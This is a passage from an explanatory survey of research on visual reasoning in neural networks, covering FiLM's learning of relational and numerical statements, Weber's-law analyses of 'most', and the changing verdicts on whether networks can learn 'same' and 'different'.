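The same approach also worked in cases where mixing had failed. With negated statements included, the pretrained network passed 85% accuracy after about 40,000 iterations and again ended near 95%. Pretraining on existential statements also let FiLM learn number statements about overlapping shapes.

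The pretrained networks had an advantage, however, because they trained for 200,000 iterations in total, while the network that saw only relational statements trained for 100,000. That network might have started to improve with more training, as FiLM did after its long plateau on simple-spatial statements. But extra training can't explain the benefit of the even mixture, because that run reached 95% in the usual 100,000 iterations, with only about half of its items relational.

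The researchers describe pretraining as more robust than mixing. Pretraining succeeded in every case they report, but they report only a few, and they did not vary the length of pretraining as they had varied the proportions of the mixture.

### Did CLEVR's easy questions carry the hard ones?

If FiLM needed easy questions to learn the hard ones in CLEVR, the training that produced its 97.7% score might have failed with a somewhat different mixture of questions. Nobody could have learned this from the score alone, because it measures a single network from a successful run.

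Kuhnle and colleagues did not test this on CLEVR itself. The best direct evidence comes from *Psycholinguistics meets Continual Learning*, in which Greco, Plank and colleagues (2019) trained the stacked-attention network on CLEVR's single-attribute questions and its attribute comparisons, separately and together. They used 125,654 training questions of each kind and averaged the results over three runs.

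FiLM scored 52% on comparison questions, barely above chance, when it was trained only on those questions. When it was trained on attribute questions as well, it scored 74% on comparisons. The number of comparison questions was the same in both cases, so the improvement came from adding the attribute questions. Adding comparison questions did not improve accuracy on attribute questions, which was 81% with or without them.

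Greco and colleagues used code from the 2017 follow-up to CLEVR, in which this design had scored about 70% on comparisons after training on all the questions. It now appears that the network needed training on the other questions to reach that score. This supports the explanation that Kuhnle and colleagues give for CLEVR, though FiLM might not have needed the other questions.

Curriculum learning worked less well in this study. When the network trained on attribute questions first and comparisons afterwards, it scored 61% on comparisons, well below the 74% it reached when the two were mixed, and its accuracy on attribute questions fell from 81% to zero. Rehearsal, which keeps a small number of the old questions in the later training, kept accuracy on attribute questions at 75%, but accuracy on comparisons was only 51%. Mixing was therefore the better choice in this experiment, whereas pretraining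 had been the safer one for FiLM on ShapeWorld. Neither result necessarily holds for other networks and tasks.

### A relational dataset that FiLM learned alone

FiLM can learn spatial relations without training on easier questions under some conditions. In *Systematic Generalization*, Bahdanau, Murty and colleagues (2018) trained it only on SQOOP, a dataset in which each picture contains five letters or digits at random positions. Each question names two of 36 possible characters and asks whether one is in a given position relative to the other (left, right, above or below). When the training questions covered all pairs of characters, FiLM had an error rate below 1% on new pictures.

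The shortcuts that might explain 85% on simple-spatial can't explain this result. Both characters in the question are always in the picture, so checking for their presence doesn't help. Each negative picture also contains other characters for which the relation holds. If the question is whether A is left of B, for instance, A is left of another character and a different one is left of B.

The ShapeWorld runs therefore don't show that FiLM can't learn relations in isolation. The failure was specific to the training configuration, and several differences between ShapeWorld and SQOOP could have caused it. SQOOP has a million training examples, twice as many as each ShapeWorld dataset. Its questions consist of three symbols, and each character has its own name. A ShapeWorld statement may describe an object by its colour, its shape or both, so "a red shape" can fit several objects in a picture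 that contains up to 14. Nobody changed these features one at a time, so the two studies don't show which of them mattered.

FiLM's success on SQOOP was also limited to familiar pairs. In the hardest version, the training questions paired each first character with only one second character. FiLM then got about 35% of the questions about new pairs wrong, compared with 50% for guessing. So it had learned the relations well enough to answer questions about new pictures, but not independently of the characters involved.

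### A trained network and its architecture

In their 2018 paper, Kuhnle and colleagues trained new FiLM networks and never tested a CLEVR-trained one on ShapeWorld. Their results therefore show what the FiLM architecture can learn from particular data under particular settings, but not whether the network that scored 97.7% on CLEVR understood "left of". The paper lists among its findings that performance on CLEVR does not transfer to all similar abstract data. This wording can suggest a broader conclusion than the experiments support, namely that a FiLM network trained on CLEVR failed on ShapeWorld.

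The CLEVR network could have learned the relation well even if its training was fragile, just as a person who learned algebra only because of an unusually good teacher can still do algebra. To find out what it had learned, a researcher would have to test the network itself, as Bahdanau, de Vries and colleagues did with CLOSURE.

The runs that stayed at chance are also weak evidence about what FiLM could learn. Kuhnle and colleagues tested only FiLM in depth, tuned it little and stopped training after a fixed number of iterations, so a different learning rate or more data might have changed the result. They wrote in the paper that FiLM is "not able" to learn relational statements, but in his thesis Kuhnle writes that it "struggles" to, and he reports different results for a version of FiLM with other settings.

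### The recommendations

Kuhnle and colleagues draw several practical conclusions, and their evidence supports some better than others. They want researchers to be more sceptical of complex architectures that have succeeded on only one dataset, and to report unstable results and failures to transfer. These recommendations follow fairly directly from the experiments, since a few failed mixtures show that success on one mixture does not guarantee success on a similar one. Readers can't know about such failures unless researchers publish them.

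Their call to stop treating datasets as tasks is also well supported for claims about ability. Nobody could have told from the total score on CLEVR that overlap could prevent FiLM from learning to count, or that a change in the proportions could prevent it from learning relations.

Kuhnle and colleagues doubt that one large, varied dataset can reliably teach a model everything a task requires, though they accept that their successful mixtures show it is possible, at least with artificial data. They expect real datasets to be worse because nobody can control their contents so closely. However, all their datasets were the same size, so they can't tell whether more data would have made the learning more reliable. Large real datasets may also contain many kinds of easy examples, which could either help or interfere.

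Curriculum learning, their proposed alternative, has the weakest support. The evidence is a few pretraining runs with extra training time, and Greco and colleagues got better results from mixing. Curriculum learning also requires someone to decide which items are easy. Kuhnle and colleagues define "simple" statements as those that FiLM learns easily, so a researcher may have to train a network on each kind of item before choosing the order. That is feasible with a generator, but much harder with photographs and questions written by people.

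Researchers still use small, adjustable tests in this way. *Exploring Synchrony for Communication in Modular Neural Networks* (2026) uses SQOOP because its generator lets researchers set how many partners each character has in training, and therefore how far a network must generalize. The paper argues that a larger benchmark could not replace SQOOP because no standard dataset has a comparable setting. It also acknowledges that SQOOP contains only simple spatial relations, so a good score on new pairs is not evidence of compositional reasoning in general.

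## Can varied scenes show which strategy a model uses?

FiLM scored 97% on statements such as "More than half the pentagons are red", but the score doesn't show how it judged them. One strategy is to pair red pentagons with pentagons of other colours and check whether any red ones are left over. Another is to estimate the numbers of red and non-red pentagons and compare them. Both strategies give the right answer in every scene if carried out without error, so correct answers don't show which one the model uses. Researchers have to find scenes in which the two strategies would lead to different errors.

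In *The meaning of "most" for visual question answering models*, Kuhnle and Copestake did this for FiLM by adapting an experiment on people.

### The experiment on people

Pietroski, Lidz and colleagues (2009), in *The Meaning of ‘Most’*, showed twelve adults 360 displays of yellow and blue dots and asked each time whether most of the dots were yellow. Each display lasted 200 milliseconds, which is too short for counting. The ratio of the smaller set to the larger varied from about 1:2 to 9:10, and there were four layouts:

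- dots scattered at random
- scattered yellow-blue pairs, with the leftover dots placed at random
- two columns of mixed colours, with a pair or a single leftover dot in each row
- two columns, one for each colour

People were about equally accurate with both scattered layouts and the mixed columns, and in all three their accuracy fell as the numbers became more equal. If they had been pairing the dots off, they should have done better when the display had already paired them. Only the fourth layout, with one column for each colour, showed a third strategy. People did well there at every ratio, apparently because they compared the lengths of the columns.

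In a follow-up, 24 other people saw only scattered pairs and had to report the colour of the leftover dots. They were more accurate than the people who had judged "most" in the same layout. The first group could therefore have paired the dots in 200 milliseconds and been more accurate, but they had not done so.

But people may not always use the same strategy. *Semantic verification is flexible and sensitive to context* (Register, Mollica and Piantadosi, 2018) varied the number of trials and removed the time limit. According to *Neural Models of the Psychosemantics of ‘Most’* (O'Sullivan and Steinert-Threlkeld, 2019), which summarizes the study, most participants reported counting or estimating, and those who did more trials were more likely to report estimating.

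### Weber's law

Psychologists attribute such quick estimates to an approximate number system, which people share with many other animals. Its errors follow Weber's law, which states that how well one can tell two quantities apart depends on their ratio. In the model that Pietroski and colleagues used, a person's estimate of *n* dots varies around *n* with a standard deviation of *wn*, where *w* is the Weber fraction. A smaller *w* means more precise estimates. The chance of correctly picking the larger of two sets, *n*₂ over *n*₁, is

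*P* = Φ((*n*₂ − *n*₁) / (*w*√(*n*₁² + *n*₂²))),

where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution.

Pietroski and colleagues found a *w* of about 0.3 for "most" in the three harder layouts. With *w* = 0.3, 6 blue dots and 8 yellow ones, the fraction in brackets is 2/(0.3 × 10) = 0.67, and the chance of a correct answer is 75%. With 12 and 16 dots, the fraction is 4/(0.3 × 20), also 0.67, so accuracy stays at 75% although the difference has doubled. With 14 and 16 dots, the difference is two, as in the first case, but accuracy falls to 62%.

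### FiLM's errors

Kuhnle and Copestake trained two FiLM networks, each on about 500,000 ShapeWorld items. The first was trained only on statements with "more than half" or "less than half" in place of "most". The second was trained on a mixture of numbers and quantifiers, in which only about 8% of the statements mentioned "half". On new items of the same kinds, the networks scored 99.4% and 98.9% respectively.

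The researchers then extended the generator to make test scenes with only two kinds of object, such as red squares and blue squares, in a ratio between 1:2 and 7:8. The objects were placed at random, in pairs, or partitioned, with each kind on its own side. Pairing should be easiest in the paired layout and hardest in the partitioned one, while the layout should matter little to a network that compares estimates. The table gives accuracy in per cent, based on 1,024 items for each combination of layout and ratio.

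| Training statements | Layout | 1:2 | 2:3 | 3:4 | 4:5 | 5:6 | 6:7 | 7:8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mixed | Random | 100 | 99 | 97 | 94 | 91 | 88 | 85 |
| Mixed | Paired | 99 | 99 | 96 | 93 | 90 | 88 | 82 |
| Mixed | Partitioned | 100 | 99 | 92 | 90 | 81 | 77 | 72 |
| "Half" only | Random | 100 | 100 | 98 | 93 | 88 | 88 | 87 |
| "Half" only | Paired | 100 | 100 | 96 | 90 | 86 | 84 | 79 |
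| "Half" only | Partitioned | 100 | 99 | 96 | 86 | 83 | 83 | 80 |

Neither network did better with pairs than with random placement at any ratio, which is evidence against a pairing strategy. The training scenes also had random placement, so the networks' familiarity with it may have hidden a small advantage for pairs. Partitioning clearly hurt the network trained on mixed statements, as one would expect if it relied partly on nearby objects. The effect on the other network was smaller and less consistent. There was only one network for each kind of training, so some of these differences may be due to chance in the training runs.

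The clearest result is about a third possible strategy, which is to compare how much of the picture each colour or shape covers. In a second set of scenes, the generator made the more numerous objects smaller, so that both kinds covered the same area on average. A network that compared only areas would have had to guess. FiLM's accuracy fell by at most five points at any ratio, so area was not its main cue, though it may have helped a little.

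Accuracy fell steadily as the numbers became more equal. Close ratios were rare in training, but Kuhnle and Copestake doubt that this explains the decline, because they would then expect a more sudden drop, and a larger one for the network that had seen few "half" statements. They also tested that network on even closer ratios, up to 10:11. It was right 75% of the time when the larger set was about 1.11 times the size of the smaller one, or 1.16 times in the partitioned layout, which correspond to Weber fractions of roughly 0.11 and 0.16. They concluded that FiLM had developed something like an approximate number system, with layout and area as secondary influences.

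Kuhnle and Copestake compare these values with the Weber fraction of 0.14 often reported for adults, but that figure comes from tasks in which people only judge which set is larger. In the experiment they adapted, people's Weber fraction was about 0.3, so FiLM was nearly three times as precise when the objects were placed at random or in pairs.

### Other strategies with the same curve

A pairing strategy that makes mistakes would also do worse at close ratios. It might use one object twice or miss another, and a single mistake matters more when only one object is left over. If such mistakes are independent, their total effect grows with the square root of the number of objects, and accuracy is roughly

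*P* = Φ((*n*₂ − *n*₁) / (*c*√(*n*₁ + *n*₂))),

where *c* measures how often mistakes occur. Each formula has one adjustable constant. If both constants are set to give FiLM's 85% at 7:8 in the random layout, the formulas predict the following accuracies, in per cent:

| | 4:5 | 5:6 | 6:7 | 7:8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weber's law | 96 | 92 | 88 | 85 |
| Independent mistakes | 91 | 89 | 87 | 85 |
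| FiLM, mixed statements | 94 | 91 | 88 | 85 |

Weber's law fits slightly better, but neither prediction is off by more than three points. At 9:10, FiLM scored about 75%, compared with predictions of 79% from Weber's law and 82% from independent mistakes. Weber's law is again closer, but these scenes contained 19 objects, more than any in training, which may have lowered accuracy.

A better test would keep the ratio fixed and change the number of objects. Weber's law predicts the same accuracy for 14 against 16 objects as for 7 against 8. If mistakes were independent, they would partly cancel out, and accuracy would rise from 85% to 93%. The FiLM results don't provide this test for close ratios because scenes had at most 15 objects. Each ratio from 4:5 to 7:8 could occur with only one pair of numbers, so scenes with closer ratios always had more objects.

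Pietroski and colleagues made this check on their human data. At a given ratio, people did slightly worse when there were more dots, the opposite of what error-prone pairing predicts. But the people who had to find the leftover dots also did worse at close ratios, although their task seemed to require pairing. Worse performance at close ratios is therefore weak evidence against pairing on its own. Kuhnle and Copestake concede in a footnote that tests of behaviour probably can't rule pairing out, and evidence from inside the network might help.

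O'Sullivan and Steinert-Threlkeld tested eight networks on a closer copy of the human experiment, with the original four layouts. Four were convolutional networks of different depths, and four processed small parts of the picture one after another. All eight did worse at close ratios. In the convolutional networks, the ratio had a significant effect on accuracy but the total number of dots did not, as Weber's law predicts. In the other four, accuracy rose slightly with more dots. Error-prone pairing would also produce this rise, but the researchers think these networks were more likely to detect dots when there were more of them.

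Weber curves fitted many of the results well, but layout affected the networks differently from people. The shallowest convolutional network had a Weber fraction of 0.36 for scattered dots, close to the human 0.32. For mixed columns, its fraction was 0.05, compared with 0.30 for people. Mixed columns were about as hard as scattered dots for people, but nearly as easy as single-colour columns for the networks. Testing only scattered dots would not have revealed this difference.

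The Weber fraction also depended on the size of the network. For randomly scattered dots, it was 0.36 in the shallowest convolutional network and 0.08 in the deepest, so a human-like value may reflect a network's limited capacity. O'Sullivan and Steinert-Threlkeld caution that networks and people could show similar patterns of error without using the same algorithm, even though using the same algorithm would produce similar patterns.

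### Errors on "exactly" and "at least"

Comparing a network's errors on different statements is another way to study how it handles numbers. In his 2020 thesis, Kuhnle trained FiLM and four other networks on statements with numbers from zero to five, and separately on statements with quantifiers such as "half" and "a third". The table gives accuracy in per cent for FiLM and for the simplest of the five, which combines the image and the statement only at the end.

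| Network and statements | Less than | At most | Exactly | Not | At least | More than |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| FiLM, numbers | 93 | 94 | 86 | 89 | 93 | 91 |
| Simplest, numbers | 78 | 81 | 64 | 70 | 77 | 76 |
| FiLM, quantifiers | 87 | 89 | 80 | 82 | 86 | 85 |
| Simplest, quantifiers | 78 | 82 | 66 | 71 | 76 | 75 |

FiLM's scores are lower than in the 2018 study, probably in part because the shapes could overlap. "Exactly" was the hardest modifier for all five networks. When Kuhnle used only "exactly" in the number statements, accuracy fell by 7 to 10 points. This suggests that the networks estimated the numbers rather than counting precisely, since a rough estimate is enough to judge most of the other statements.

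The order of difficulty doesn't show what kind of estimate the networks made. If three shapes are green, a network that estimates four will still accept "at least three shapes are green" but will wrongly reject "exactly three". This is true whether its errors follow Weber's law or it occasionally counts an overlapping shape twice. The order was also very similar in all five networks, despite their different designs, so it may depend more on the statements than on any network's strategy.

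The results for individual numbers don't clearly support Weber's law either, because larger numbers weren't always harder. "Two" was the hardest number for every network, and FiLM scored 89% on it and 91% on "five". Five was the largest number in any statement, so a network may often have needed to recognise only that there were many objects. Among the quantifiers, "all" was the easiest, followed by "no", while "a third" and "a quarter" were the hardest. A single exception refutes "all" or "no", but checking "a third" requires comparing two quantities.

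### Number tests for newer models

Researchers have begun to apply similar tests to large pretrained models. *NumerosityVLM* (2026) introduces a benchmark for vision-language models based on research into human number perception. It notes that people recognise the number of objects quickly and almost without error when there are four or fewer, and that their estimates of larger numbers follow Weber's law but also depend on the objects' size, density and spread. Most counting datasets with larger numbers use complex photographs, which make it hard to trace errors to any one of these factors.

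In *Quantification and object perception in Multimodal Large Language Models* (2025), people and five models estimated the proportion of black squares in images. The two models that reason before answering, o4-mini and GLM-4.6V, were closer to people's estimates than GPT-4o, Gemma 3 and Molmo 2. The study suggests that differences in approximate number systems may partly explain why some models use quantifiers differently from people. But a reasoning model might get close to human estimates by counting squares one by one, so similar estimates are weak evidence that it has a similar approximate number system.

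Models with similar scores can make different patterns of errors. *Weber's Law in Transformer Magnitude Representations* (2026) tested two language models on comparing numbers in text. Llama scored 78.5% and Mistral 74.8%. Llama's accuracy rose from 75.2% when the larger number was 1.05 times the smaller to 89.2% when it was three times as large. Mistral's accuracy depended more on the absolute difference between the numbers, and the study suggests that it may have used a strategy of computing exact values. Llama's estimated Weber fraction was 0.20, but the 95% confidence interval of 0.04 to 0.36 is too wide for a useful comparison with people.

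### A shortcut created by the generator

A network that only guessed would be right about half the time, so a score well below that suggests it is using some other strategy. Kuhnle tested networks on combinations, such as red squares, that never appeared in the training pictures. On statements that mentioned these combinations, all the networks scored only 28% to 30%.

The generator may have taught the networks to do this, since in training it used these combinations only to make statements false, and the text-only network learned to reject them. In validation, held-out combinations appeared in 7.5% of the existential statements, and the text-only network got all of these right. They appeared in 14.5% of the logical statements, and it got 88% of these right. The test pictures could contain red squares, and rejecting such statements then gave wrong answers. A network that always answered "false"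 would score 28% to 30% if that was the share of false statements.

Kuhnle describes the pattern only for the text-only network and attributes the other networks' low scores to overfitting to the training combinations. Some evidence supports this. On test statements that mentioned a shape but no colour, FiLM's accuracy fell to 68% in scenes with several objects, compared with 95% in validation. A statement such as "There is a square" doesn't mention a held-out combination, so the cue in the wording can't explain the drop. FiLM apparently had trouble recognising some shapes in unfamiliar colours. That would also make it reject true statements about red squares.

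Kuhnle also increased the number of held-out combinations from six to thirteen, mostly by adding pentagons and grey shapes. FiLM's validation accuracy stayed at 99%, but its test accuracy fell from 85% to 79%, mainly because it more often rejected statements containing "pentagon" or "grey". Both explanations fit this result. A researcher could tell them apart by keeping held-out combinations out of the false training statements and training the network again. If it still rejected true statements about red squares, the wording of the false statements could not be the cause.

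## Why has the verdict on judging "same" and "different" kept changing?

Few experiments have tested how networks judge "most", but researchers have spent more than a decade studying whether networks can tell if two shapes in a picture are identical. Between 2018 and 2025, different groups concluded that convolutional networks struggle to learn this relation, that they learn it well, that they cannot learn it, and that they can learn it with a different training algorithm. Most of the measurements are still valid. Each study changed something in the training or test configuration that earlier studies had kept fixed, and several conclusions were overturned because they extended to configurations that nobody had tested.

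The relation between "same" and "different" objects seems simple. Pigeons, dolphins, rats and bees can all learn the concept of "same", and newborn ducklings have learned it from one example. In *Evaluating the Progress of Deep Learning for Visual Relational Concepts*, Stabinger, Peer and colleagues (2020) distinguish perceptual concepts such as "cup", which apply to a single object because of how it looks, from relational concepts, which need at least two objects. "Same" is relational and has no particular appearance. Two identical stars and two identical squares have in common only that each pair matches.

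### Twenty-three problems

The Synthetic Visual Reasoning Test (SVRT), which Fleuret and colleagues published in 2011, consists of 23 problems. In each, the learner must work out from labelled examples the rule that sorts pictures of closed black outlines into two classes. In problem 1, the two shapes in a picture are either identical or different. In problem 9, the learner must recognise pictures in which the largest of three shapes lies between the other two. People usually need twenty examples or fewer.

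Convolutional networks had done badly on many of these problems, but each study had tried few designs, so unsuitable settings might have caused the failures. Ricci, Kim and Serre (2018), in *Same-different problems strain convolutional neural networks*, therefore trained nine networks on every problem, one for each combination of three depths (two, four or six convolutional layers) and three filter sizes. For each problem, they kept the score of the best network.

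The networks did consistently worse on problems whose descriptions contained words like "same" or "identical" than on those with spatial phrases like "left of" or "touching". In problem 20, the hardest for the networks, one shape must be a mirror image of the other. People learned this rule from about six examples on average, while the best network was not significantly above chance after a million examples.

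The best and worst networks differed by less than 10% on the spatial problems, but larger networks did significantly better than smaller ones on the same-different problems. Ricci and colleagues concluded that a poor choice of hyperparameters could not explain the low scores. But their results also suggested that size mattered specifically for same-different problems, and none of their networks had more than six convolutional layers.

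### Two tasks with the same pictures

The difference might also have come from SVRT's pictures. Problem 1 uses two shapes and problem 9 uses three, for example, so one problem could be harder than another for reasons unrelated to its rule. Ricci and colleagues therefore built a generator called parametric SVRT (PSVRT). Its pictures contain small square items, each filled with a random pattern of two values. Three settings control the item width, the number of items and the image width.

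Each picture is used in two tasks. In the same-different task, the network must determine whether at least two items are identical. In the spatial task, it must determine whether the items are arranged more horizontally or more vertically. Both tasks draw on the same distribution of pictures, so any difference in difficulty must come from the rule.

*Not-So-CLEVR* (Kim, Ricci and Serre, 2018), a longer paper by the same three researchers, explains why they varied the settings. A network that can learn the intended rule should learn it about equally easily with small or large images, but one that memorises examples should have more trouble as the images become more varied. They therefore trained new networks ten times for each setting, on 20 million images, and measured how quickly and how far accuracy rose.

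They started with a network that could learn both tasks from pictures with two items, each 4 pixels wide, in an image 60 pixels wide. They then varied one setting at a time. The network learned the spatial task immediately in every run and came close to 100%. On the same-different task, the three settings had different effects:

- Item width, from 3 to 7 pixels, made no significant difference.
- Increasing the number of items from two to six lowered the accuracy that the network reached.
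- Increasing the image width from 30 to 180 pixels also lowered accuracy. In images wider than 60 pixels, more than half the runs never rose above chance.

Networks with more filters or twice as many layers reached higher accuracy when they learned, but more of their runs failed to learn at all.

The result for item width suggests that the network was not memorising items. An item *m* pixels wide can have 2^(*m*²) patterns, which is 512 for 3 pixels and about 560 trillion for 7, so memorisation should have made wider items much harder. Ricci and colleagues suggest that the network instead learned "subtraction templates", filters with a positive and a negative region in which two identical items cancel out. Each template works for only one arrangement of the two items. An image 180 pixels wide allows about 45 times as many offsets between two 4-pixel items as a 30-pixel-wide image, so the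 network would need many more templates.

This explanation fits the effects of item width and image width. It fits the effect of item number less well, because the researchers expected extra items to make almost no difference to such a network.

Kim and colleagues also tested the relation network, which had scored 97.1% on CLEVR's attribute comparisons. It struggled to learn sameness and tended to overfit to particular items, but a network that received the two items in separate channels learned the task easily. The researchers concluded that abstract visual reasoning requires separating objects and handling their representations, presumably through feedback. The networks they had tested were feedforward, passing information through the layers once, from input to output.

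This conclusion went further than the evidence. The failed runs, like FiLM's failure on relational statements, showed only that some networks did not learn the task under some training configurations.

### A deeper network

In *Five Points to Check when Comparing Visual Perception in Humans and Machines*, Funke, Borowski and colleagues (2020) repeated the SVRT experiment with ResNet-50, a 50-layer feedforward convolutional network. They started with a version pretrained on ImageNet's photographs and trained it on 28,000 pictures per problem, whereas Kim and colleagues had used a million. The network reached high accuracy on all 23 problems.

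The claim that feedforward networks need an extra mechanism to solve these problems was therefore wrong. The same-different problems were still harder, though, since ResNet-50 again did worse on them when it had only 1,000 training pictures.

Funke and colleagues warn that a task can be hard for a network to learn without being impossible. They also argue that even a difference in difficulty would not show that feedback matters. People have a lifetime of visual experience, so nobody knows whether they would find the two kinds of problem equally easy if they had to learn both from scratch. Brains differ from these networks in many ways besides feedback, and a small change in a network's design can make a task much easier to learn. Finally, a mechanism that helps one network may be sufficient for the task without being necessary.

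The two kinds of problem seem to place different demands on people. *Differential Involvement of EEG Oscillatory Components...* reports that brain activity differed between sameness and spatial tasks, and attributes the difference to working memory and attention. This is evidence about how people solve the tasks, but a network might solve them differently.

Funke and colleagues had changed both the network's depth and its pretraining, so their experiment could not show which was responsible. In *Understanding the Computational Demands Underlying Visual Reasoning* (2021), Vaishnav, Cadene and colleagues trained ResNets of 18, 50 and 152 layers from random starting weights. The 50-layer network needed 500 pictures to reach good accuracy on seven of the spatial problems, but 120,000 on problem 21, a same-different problem. Even this hard problem therefore did not require pretraining, given enough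 data.

Vaishnav and colleagues also grouped the problems by how accuracy changed with network depth and training data, without using the problems' descriptions. This grouping mostly reproduced the division between spatial and same-different problems, but three problems switched groups. Two that Kim and colleagues had counted as spatial turned out to require both kinds of judgement. The third, Problem 15, involves judging whether four shapes are identical, but its accuracy followed the pattern of the spatial problems. The researchers suspect a shortcut, because the four shapes form a square when they are identical and a trapezoid when they are not, so a network could solve the problem without comparing the shapes.

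### New kinds of shape

Another experiment by Funke and colleagues showed why high accuracy on SVRT might not mean much. They trained ResNet-50 to tell closed outlines from open ones, and it scored 99.95% on new pictures of the same kind. When they changed the colour or width of the lines, its accuracy fell almost to chance.

Puebla and Bowers (2022), in *Can deep convolutional neural networks support relational reasoning in the same-different task?*, used similar tests for sameness, training ResNets on SVRT's problem 1 and testing them on nine new sets of pictures with the same rule but different shapes. They scored the networks by AUC, the probability that a network rates a random "same" picture as more likely to be "same" than a random "different" one. AUC is 0.5 for guessing and 1 for perfect discrimination. A badly placed cutoff between the two answers lowers accuracy but not AUC.

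The best version of ResNet-50 scored above 0.9 on new SVRT pictures and above 0.8 on three sets of similar outlines. Its score fell to between 0.7 and 0.8 when the lines were two pixels wide instead of one, and to 0.7 or lower with filled shapes, coloured outlines, arrows or bent lines. The relation was the same in every set, so the network had evidently not learned it in a form that applied to every shape.

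Puebla and Bowers then widened the training to see whether the networks had simply lacked suitable experience:

- They trained networks on nine of the ten sets and tested them on the tenth. Scores improved, but every network still did poorly on bent lines and was barely acceptable on arrows.
- They added a spatial task that used pictures from every set, so that the networks had experience with all the shapes. The networks learned this task almost perfectly, but the ResNets still did poorly on sameness with bent lines and arrows.
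- They trained networks on both tasks with all ten sets and tested them on four more. The networks did acceptably on rectangles and poorly on straight lines, connected squares and connected circles. They mostly erred by calling different shapes "same".
- They gave each object its own channel, as Kim and colleagues had done. This helped with some shapes but not others, so separating the objects was not enough for general success.

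The networks may have learned to judge whether two shapes are roughly alike. In SVRT's "different" pictures, the two shapes are separate random outlines that usually differ in many places. In some of the sets that remained difficult, the two shapes differ in only one respect, such as which way an arrowhead points or which of two circles is on top. A network that compared shapes only roughly would do well on SVRT but call many of these pairs "same". Rough comparison can't explain the poor scores on filled and coloured shapes after training on SVRT alone, though, because the "different" pairs in those sets were also separate random shapes.

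Puebla and Bowers concluded that same-different relations are "beyond the scope of current DCNNs" (deep convolutional neural networks). They had varied the shapes and the training data much more widely than anyone before, but all their networks contained a ResNet and learned by the usual method. In an article republished by Nautilus, Puebla thought it "very unlikely" that convolutional networks would solve the problem by themselves. Funke agreed that the networks were not generalizing the concept but advised caution about claiming that such networks can't learn it.

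### Other networks and other pretraining

Tartaglini, Feucht and colleagues (2023), in *Deep Neural Networks Can Learn Generalizable Same-Different Visual Relations*, varied the architecture, the pretraining and the training shapes together. They compared ResNet-50 with a vision transformer, which divides the picture into patches and can compare any two of them from its first layer. Each network started from random weights, ImageNet training or CLIP, which trains a network to match 400 million images with their captions. The researchers then trained each version on 6,400 pictures of one kind of object and tested it on four kinds.

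Networks that started from random weights stayed at chance (50%) on squiggles, which resemble SVRT's shapes. The table gives the median accuracy, in per cent, over five runs of the vision transformer with CLIP pretraining.

| Trained on | Squiggles | Handwritten characters | Coloured shapes | Photographed objects |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Squiggles | 99.6 | 97.7 | 99.1 | 96.7 |
| Handwritten characters | 55.3 | 99.4 | 99.6 | 91.2 |
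| Coloured shapes | 50.0 | 55.4 | 100 | 100 |
| Photographed objects | 50.0 | 68.0 | 99.8 | 100 |

The network did well on everything after training on squiggles, but after training on coloured shapes it was perfect on photographed objects and no better than chance on squiggles. A researcher who had used only coloured shapes and photographs would have had a seemingly convincing out-of-distribution test, with scores of 99.8% and 100%, and might have concluded that the network had learned the general relation.

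The training data explain much of this. Two "different" coloured shapes always differed in colour, texture and outline, so a network could tell them apart by comparing any one of these. Tartaglini and colleagues then tested pairs that matched in colour and texture but not in outline. The network trained on coloured shapes classified 89% of these pairs as "same", compared with 2% for a network trained on the same shapes in plain grey. Squiggles have no colour or texture to compare, which is probably why they were the best training set.

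The CLIP-pretrained transformers also reached 80% to 90% on realistic images of three-dimensional objects, where two copies of an object could be rotated differently, so matching pixels was not enough. But one of the five runs on squiggles generalized much worse than the others, so even the best training configuration did not always work.

These results refute the claim that neural networks in general can't learn the relation. They are weaker evidence against Puebla and Bowers's conclusion about convolutional networks, because ResNet-50, with the same pretraining and trained on the same squiggles, scored only 82% to 87% on the other three kinds. The four sets also contain nothing like the arrows or bent lines that had been most difficult.

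*Beyond the Doors of Perception* (Lepori, Tartaglini and colleagues, 2024) used a harder task. Each picture contained two pairs of objects, and the network had to determine whether both pairs showed the same relation. Two identical circles and two identical squares count as a match, and so do two pairs of unlike objects. Vision transformers pretrained with CLIP or DINOv2 scored at least 97%.

A transformer trained from random weights stayed at chance accuracy. Lepori and colleagues added two terms to its training objective, one to encourage it to represent colour and shape separately and the other to encourage it to process individual objects before comparing them. Accuracy rose to 94.1%, and to 77.4% on combinations of colour and shape not seen in training. Neither term was enough alone. Large-scale pretraining was therefore not the only way to learn this harder task.

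### The same small networks with another algorithm

In *Convolutional Neural Networks Can (Meta-)Learn the Same-Different Relation*, Gupta, Rane and colleagues (2025) used a different algorithm to train the small convolutional networks of Kim and colleagues. They took ten kinds of shape, one from SVRT's problem 1 and nine from the sets by Puebla and Bowers, and treated each as a separate task.

Ordinary training looks for weights *φ* that make the total error over all tasks, Σₜ *L*ₜ(*φ*), as small as possible. Meta-learning, in the version they used, looks for starting weights *θ* that work well after a small adjustment to each task. It minimises

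Σₜ *L*ₜ(*θ* − *α*∇*L*ₜ(*θ*)),

where ∇*L*ₜ(*θ*) is the direction in which the error on task *t* rises fastest and *α* is the size of the adjustment. Training consists of short episodes, each with one kind of shape. A copy of the network practises on 4 to 10 labelled pictures and then answers questions about three others. The algorithm changes the original weights so that the next copy would do better on those three. A detail that helps only with the practice pictures is therefore of little use, and a general way of comparing shapes is of more use.

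Gupta and colleagues used the same pictures to compare ordinary training with meta-learning. With ordinary training, networks with two, four and six convolutional layers mostly stayed at chance, even on new pictures of familiar kinds. With meta-learning, the six-layer network was almost perfect on all ten kinds. The two-layer network stayed at chance on most of them, so meta-learning helped only when the network was deep enough.

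The researchers then left one kind of shape out of training and tested the six-layer network on it. Accuracy was about 95% on every kind except arrows, bent lines and a set with scrambled shapes. Those three had also been the hardest for the ResNets of Puebla and Bowers. Bent lines were again the worst, though accuracy stayed above chance.

This result undermines the claim that convolutional networks cannot learn the relation, because a small one generalized it to most new kinds of shape without pretraining. The earlier failures still hold for ordinary training, and the three hardest sets remained difficult even with a completely different method. The comparison with the ResNets may also be unequal. If the final tests used episodes, as the training did, the small network could train on a few labelled pictures of the new shapes before answering, which the ResNets could not.

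### How both verdicts went too far

Results from configurations that the researchers had not tried cast doubt on the negative verdicts. Kim and colleagues had not tried deep networks, and Puebla and Bowers had not tried meta-learning. More runs with the same settings would have made their measurements more precise but would not have strengthened the evidence for the broader claim.

High accuracy on SVRT showed only that ResNets could learn to compare SVRT's shapes. Even the best results since then don't establish that a network has learned "same" in general. The meta-trained network had trouble with three of the ten kinds of shape, and the best vision transformer's performance depended on its training shapes and, in some runs, on the random seed.

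### Matching patterns in 2026

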